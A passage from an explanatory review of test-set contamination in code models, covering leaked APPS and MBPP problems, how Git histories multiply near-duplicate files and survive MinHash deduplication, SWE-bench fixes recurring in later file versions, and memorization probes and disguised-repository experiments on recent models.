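Exact copies mainly helped with the copied problems, as would be expected from memorization. Rewritten copies helped about as much with the other problems as with the ones they were based on, and more with HumanEval. This looks more like the effect of general practice in Python. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The training examples also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and Olmo 3 may have improved partly by imitating it.

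### Why leaked items score higher

Zhou and colleagues compared StarCoder's scores on leaked and clean test problems in APPS.

| Model | pass@1, leaked | pass@1, clean | pass@3, leaked | pass@3, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 7 billion | 4.4% | 0.9% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| StarCoder, 3 billion | 3.7% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| StarCoder, 1 billion | 3.7% | 0.3% | 11.1% | 0.9% |

They attribute the largest model's 4.9-fold lead at pass@1 to leakage. The percentages fit 45 leaked problems, of which that model solved six in three attempts and the smaller models solved five. A set of 90 with twice as many solved would also fit. At the clean rate, only one problem out of 45 would be solved, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 45 problems are less than 1% of the 5,000 in the test set, and removing them would lower the model's overall pass@1 by only about 0.03 points.

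Like copied files, the leaked problems may also be easier, since people are more likely to publish solutions to old, popular or simple problems. APPS ranges from introductory to competition problems, and Zhou and colleagues don't compare leaked and clean problems of equal difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a match in the training data.

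Comparing a model's results on problems from before and after its training doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of overlap, because the newer problems may also be harder. For example, Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did up to five times worse on LeetCode problems introduced after January 2022, but greater difficulty could explain some of that drop.

StarCoder's confidence gives no clear sign of memorization. Zhou and colleagues ranked 1,300 benchmark items, half of them leaked, by the model's perplexity. Usually 40% to 50% of the items with the lowest perplexity had leaked, no more than random picking would give. The items came from many benchmarks, so differences between tasks could have hidden an effect.

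Riddell and colleagues used a second model to test whether problems with solutions in StarCoderBase's training data were simply easier. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions had a perfect match in its training data and 33.8% of the others. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on a different collection, solved only 11.5% of the same 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of the whole test set. These problems were harder than average for a model that had mostly not seen them, so easiness can't explain StarCoderBase's higher score on them.

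This check doesn't work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in CodeGen-NL's training data also have one in StarCoderBase's. Many of these problems are also trivial, such as adding two numbers. Even on MBPP, StarCoderBase may have gained from practice with similar functions rather than from remembering particular solutions. It failed some problems whose solutions had at least ten matches in its training data. In one, it had to add every second number down from n but added all the numbers below n instead. This is consistent with Yang, Lin and colleagues' finding that seeing an answer without its question doesn't help.

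Their renaming experiment gives a more direct estimate because each leaked item has a control of nearly the same difficulty. The gain of at most 22% is far smaller than the two-fold and five-fold gaps between leaked and clean problems, although similarity to reference code and the share of solved problems are different measures. The estimate may also be too low, because a model that has memorized the original can still recognize a renamed copy, so leakage may raise the control scores too.

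## Repository histories and SWE-bench fixes

A Git repository contains every committed version of its files. Each commit that edits a file adds a new version of the whole file, even if only one line differs. The Stack contains a single snapshot of each repository, in which a file appears once. Some newer training sets also include the history, so a file with 30 versions can appear 30 times.

Chopra (2026) measured how much of a repository's history consists of near-copies and which of them MinHash removes. The paper is titled *Git History Is a Pangenome*, after the text-indexing term for one text in many nearly identical variants. Chopra also counted how often the answers to SWE-bench, a test built from real bug fixes, recur in later versions of the same files.

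### Why training sets include histories

A snapshot contains finished code but not how programmers change it, which a model needs to learn to fix bugs in existing projects. CommitPack, a dataset of 57.7 million commits, therefore pairs the contents of a file before and after each change. Chopra also cites Seed-Coder, whose developers used about 100 billion tokens of commit data, and training sets for coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own). Some of those sets recreate repositories as they stood at thousands of past commits.

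Training on whole files from successive versions of a repository is repetitive, because most of each new version is the same as the last. StarCoder's developers reduced this repetition by usually training on only the changed passage and up to 32 lines around it. Deduplication makes no sense for this data, because the model should learn the difference between two nearly identical versions. Deduplication does matter for datasets that treat each version as a separate document.

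### How SWE-bench tests a fix

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories. An issue is a bug report or feature request, which developers usually resolve with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the benchmark's creators selected merged pull requests that were linked to an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests to confirm that some failed before the fix and passed after it.

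The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch. It doesn't see the tests or the maintainers' fix, called the gold patch. A patch solves the task if the tests that used to fail now pass and the other tests still pass. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, which became the usual version.

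The gold patch is part of the repository's public history. Once maintainers merge it, every version of the file contains the answer until someone rewrites those lines.

### How much a history repeats

Chopra drew 306 repositories at random from about 122,000 active projects in eight languages, excluding forks. A second set of 25 mature repositories, chosen by hand, includes the 12 from SWE-bench. For each repository, Chopra added up the sizes of all distinct versions of its text files and divided the total by the size of the current files.

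The median was 19 in the random sample and 89 in the mature set, with a maximum of 175 for xarray, a library for scientific data. Half of the current code in a typical repository is in files with at most five versions, so a smaller number of frequently edited files must account for much of the repetition. Excluding deleted files lowers the median for the random sample to 13.

Exact hashing removes almost none of this text. Chopra then ran BigCode's released MinHash script on all the versions, with the 5-token shingles and 256 hashes that BigCode used for SantaCoder. The table shows how much text remained, as a multiple of the current code.

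| | Random sample | Mature repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | 19 | 89 |
| Exact copies removed | 19 | 89 |
| MinHash, threshold 0.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| MinHash, threshold 0.85 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| MinHash, threshold 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The MinHash figures for mature repositories come from only ten of the 25. Chopra lacked the computing resources to include four of the largest histories, among them Django's, and can't say whether leaving them out raises or lowers the result.

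MinHash removes so much because most commits change little text. In the median repository, only 8.7% of the text in changed files was new in the random sample, and 1.9% in the mature set. Text counted as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 64 bytes (about 16 tokens) that had occurred before. Successive versions of a file therefore usually match, and chains of matches link them into one group. If developers rewrite a file gradually over fifty commits, only one version may remain, but a single large edit can start a new group. A higher threshold breaks these chains more often, so more versions remain.

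The result stays above one copy partly because deleted files leave survivors as well.

These figures describe the largest dataset possible from a repository's history, and published datasets use only part of a history. In the mature set, commits that change a single file contain 17.5 times as much code as the current version, and commits that change up to five text files contain 58 times as much. Chopra knows of no published dataset whose developers ran MinHash across versions, so the reduction to two copies is what developers could achieve with existing tools.

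### Which version survives

BigCode's script keeps the first member it reads from each group of near-duplicates. Chopra sorted the versions by hash, so their order was unrelated to their dates. The current version survived for 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature set. For the other files, a model would train on an older version or on a similar file from elsewhere in the repository.

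This rule is least likely to keep the current version of files that developers edit often. If all v versions of a file form one group and the rule keeps one at random, the current version is kept with probability 1/v. A file's only version is normally kept, but for a file with 26 versions, the median for source files in the mature set, the chance is about 4%. The averages are higher, at 52% and 40%, because many files have few versions or have versions that fall into several groups.

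Sorting the versions from newest to oldest before running the script raised the share to 94% in both sets. The remaining text grew only slightly, from 2.0 to 2.1 times the current code in the random sample and from 2.0 to 2.2 times in the mature set. The other 6% are probably files that share a group with a newer file.

The program that deduplicated The Stack v2 ranks copies of a file by licence, stars and forks, and then by date. This ranking would keep the newest version of a file if the program received several, but it received only one revision of each repository. Chopra cites an earlier finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 were out of date. The newer version was a bug fix for about a sixth of these files.

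Chopra argues that the newest version is the better default because it matches current libraries and conventions. This is plausible but untested. Keeping the newest version also makes a benchmark answer more likely to stay in the data.

### Later versions that contain the answer

Chopra could apply the gold patch cleanly and test for its lines in 2,229 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. A later version of a patched file counts as carrying the fix if it contains at least 90% of the patch's substantive added lines exactly, including indentation. A line is substantive if it has at least 12 characters other than spaces. If a patch has fewer than ten such lines, the file must therefore contain all of them.

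The median fix appears in 18 later versions of the file on the project's main line of development, and in 24 across all branches. Within a year of the fix, the median is already eight, and 64% of fixes appear in at least ten later versions. The median ranges from 10 for Django and Astropy to 44 for Matplotlib. A developer who hashes the fixed file and deletes exact matches removes only that version, not the later ones that also contain the fix.

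The test is weak for very short patches. One Django fix adds these two lines:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The second line is too short to count, so a version counts as containing this fix if the first line appears anywhere in it. About 23% of the tasks have patches with only one or two substantive lines. In 9.1% of these cases, the lines had already appeared before the fix, compared with 2.8% for longer patches, so some of the matches are accidental. Copies in forks and other projects would add to the count, but Chopra did not search for them.

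Deduplication reduces the number of copies but can't be relied on to remove them all, because the script keeps one member of every group. Suppose a file has 30 versions, all in one group, and the last nine contain the fix. If the script keeps a version at random, there is a 30% chance that it contains the fix. If the script keeps the newest version, the fix stays unless someone has since rewritten it. Files that changed a lot after the fix may form several groups, and the script may keep a version containing the fix from each. Chopra estimates that 77% of the versions containing the fix are similar enough to the fixed file to join its group, but did not trace them through the script.

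Decontamination therefore has to cover every version that reaches the training set. A text filter like those in the previous section can find these copies if it matches single lines or short runs, but one that matches only the whole patch could miss a version with one altered line. Filtering before deduplication deletes all the fixed versions and leaves the newest unfixed one, which may be years old. Filtering after deduplication scans far less text, but it can delete the only surviving version of the file.

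Developers can exclude the 12 SWE-bench repositories by name, though this misses copies elsewhere. They can also use only code from before the fixes. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a training set built from pull requests and commits. Its developers removed samples related to SWE-bench Verified.

Chopra trained no model, so the 18 versions are evidence of exposure, not of score inflation. Later versions of a file contain the fix without the issue it resolves, and Yang, Lin and colleagues found that answers without their questions gave models little advantage. Commit data could help models more, since a commit usually includes a message describing the change.

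### Whether models remember SWE-bench

Researchers have tested finished models for signs of such exposure. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a repository's name and an issue's text and asked which file needed fixing. In a second test, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. These are the results for Claude Opus 4, where overlap is the share of 5-token runs in its functions that also occur in the real ones.

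| Source of issues | Right file, all issues | Right file, no path in the issue | Overlap with the real function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 66% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 71% | 65% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 56% | 47% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 56% | 42% | 13.9% |

OpenAI's o3 found the right file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified issues, the highest share of any model tested. For other popular projects, the abstract gives a maximum of 53%, but the paper's chart shows 56% for Claude Opus 4.

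The drop on newer issues from the same repositories suggests that the models learned older code and its fixes especially well. It doesn't show that they memorized particular answers, because newer issues may concern files that did not exist when the models were trained. Also, someone who knows Django well could often name the right file from a bug report without having seen the fix.

Liang and colleagues tested for verbatim memorization by giving models the code just before each changed passage. The continuation exactly matched at least one passage of the gold patch in 11.7% to 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the model. Some passages may be a single predictable line, and the researchers did not run this test on other repositories for comparison.

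OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives clearer examples. GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another patch word for word, and GPT-5.2 recalled the two-line Django fix above. All three models had memorized some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many.

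Such memories help most when the hidden tests require something the issue doesn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, they require a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which Django release had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, when the best was 80.9%.

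A model can solve some SWE-bench tasks without remembering the fix from training, because the issue text or comments already contain it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check that found the solution there for 32.67% of successful patches.

### Scores on disguised repositories

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiarity contributes to the score. They disguised the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified by rewording issues, renaming files, functions and classes, reordering definitions, and rewriting code near the fix without changing what it does. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt.

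| Model | Original | Names changed | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

Gemini fell the most, by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. New names account for most of the fall in the other three models, and rewording the issue made almost no difference.

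The disguise might simply make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that developers had opened after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but the sample is small. A fall in the same proportion as on Verified would have meant solving only four or five fewer issues, a difference that chance could have hidden.

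The experiment also doesn't separate memorized fixes from general knowledge of a repository. A model that has learned Django's class names finds the right file sooner, which helps a developer working on Django as much as it helps the benchmark score. The 6 to 14 points therefore overstate the inflation for developers working on these 12 projects, but are informative for someone whose code is private.

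Recent models can reproduce much longer stretches of public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to build whole programs from a specification and compares the results with the original repositories. On 30 tasks, more than half of the 12-token runs in Claude Fable 5's code also occurred in the original, and on one task 98% did. Eight other models did not exceed 50% on any task, so the specifications alone don't require such close matches.

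### What newer benchmarks do

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live keep adding new issues, so a model can be tested on fixes made after its training. Chen and colleagues point out that such collections are small and cover fewer kinds of issue. The collections also need constant renewal, because each fix enters the public history as soon as maintainers merge it.

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks from other repositories. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement because it found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit found about 30% of the 731 public tasks broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a model that fails only about 20% of the tasks must have passed some of the broken ones. Overly lax tests explain some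 of these passes, but by OpenAI's counts they affect too few tasks to explain them all. The model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions, whether by luck, by inference from nearby code or from memory.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines this problem in SWE-Milestone, another benchmark with tests from real projects. In 25 of the benchmark's 98 graded tasks, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the description neither stated nor implied. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, but removing them left the ranking of models largely unchanged. In four other benchmarks, Ding found almost no such tests where the creators had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

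In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

Other benchmarks avoid existing fixes. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 tasks, with new reference solutions, on 87 public projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Pigott released 24 tasks and kept the other 76 private to limit leakage. The surrounding code is still public, so a model may have learned a project's code in training even if it has never seen the solution.
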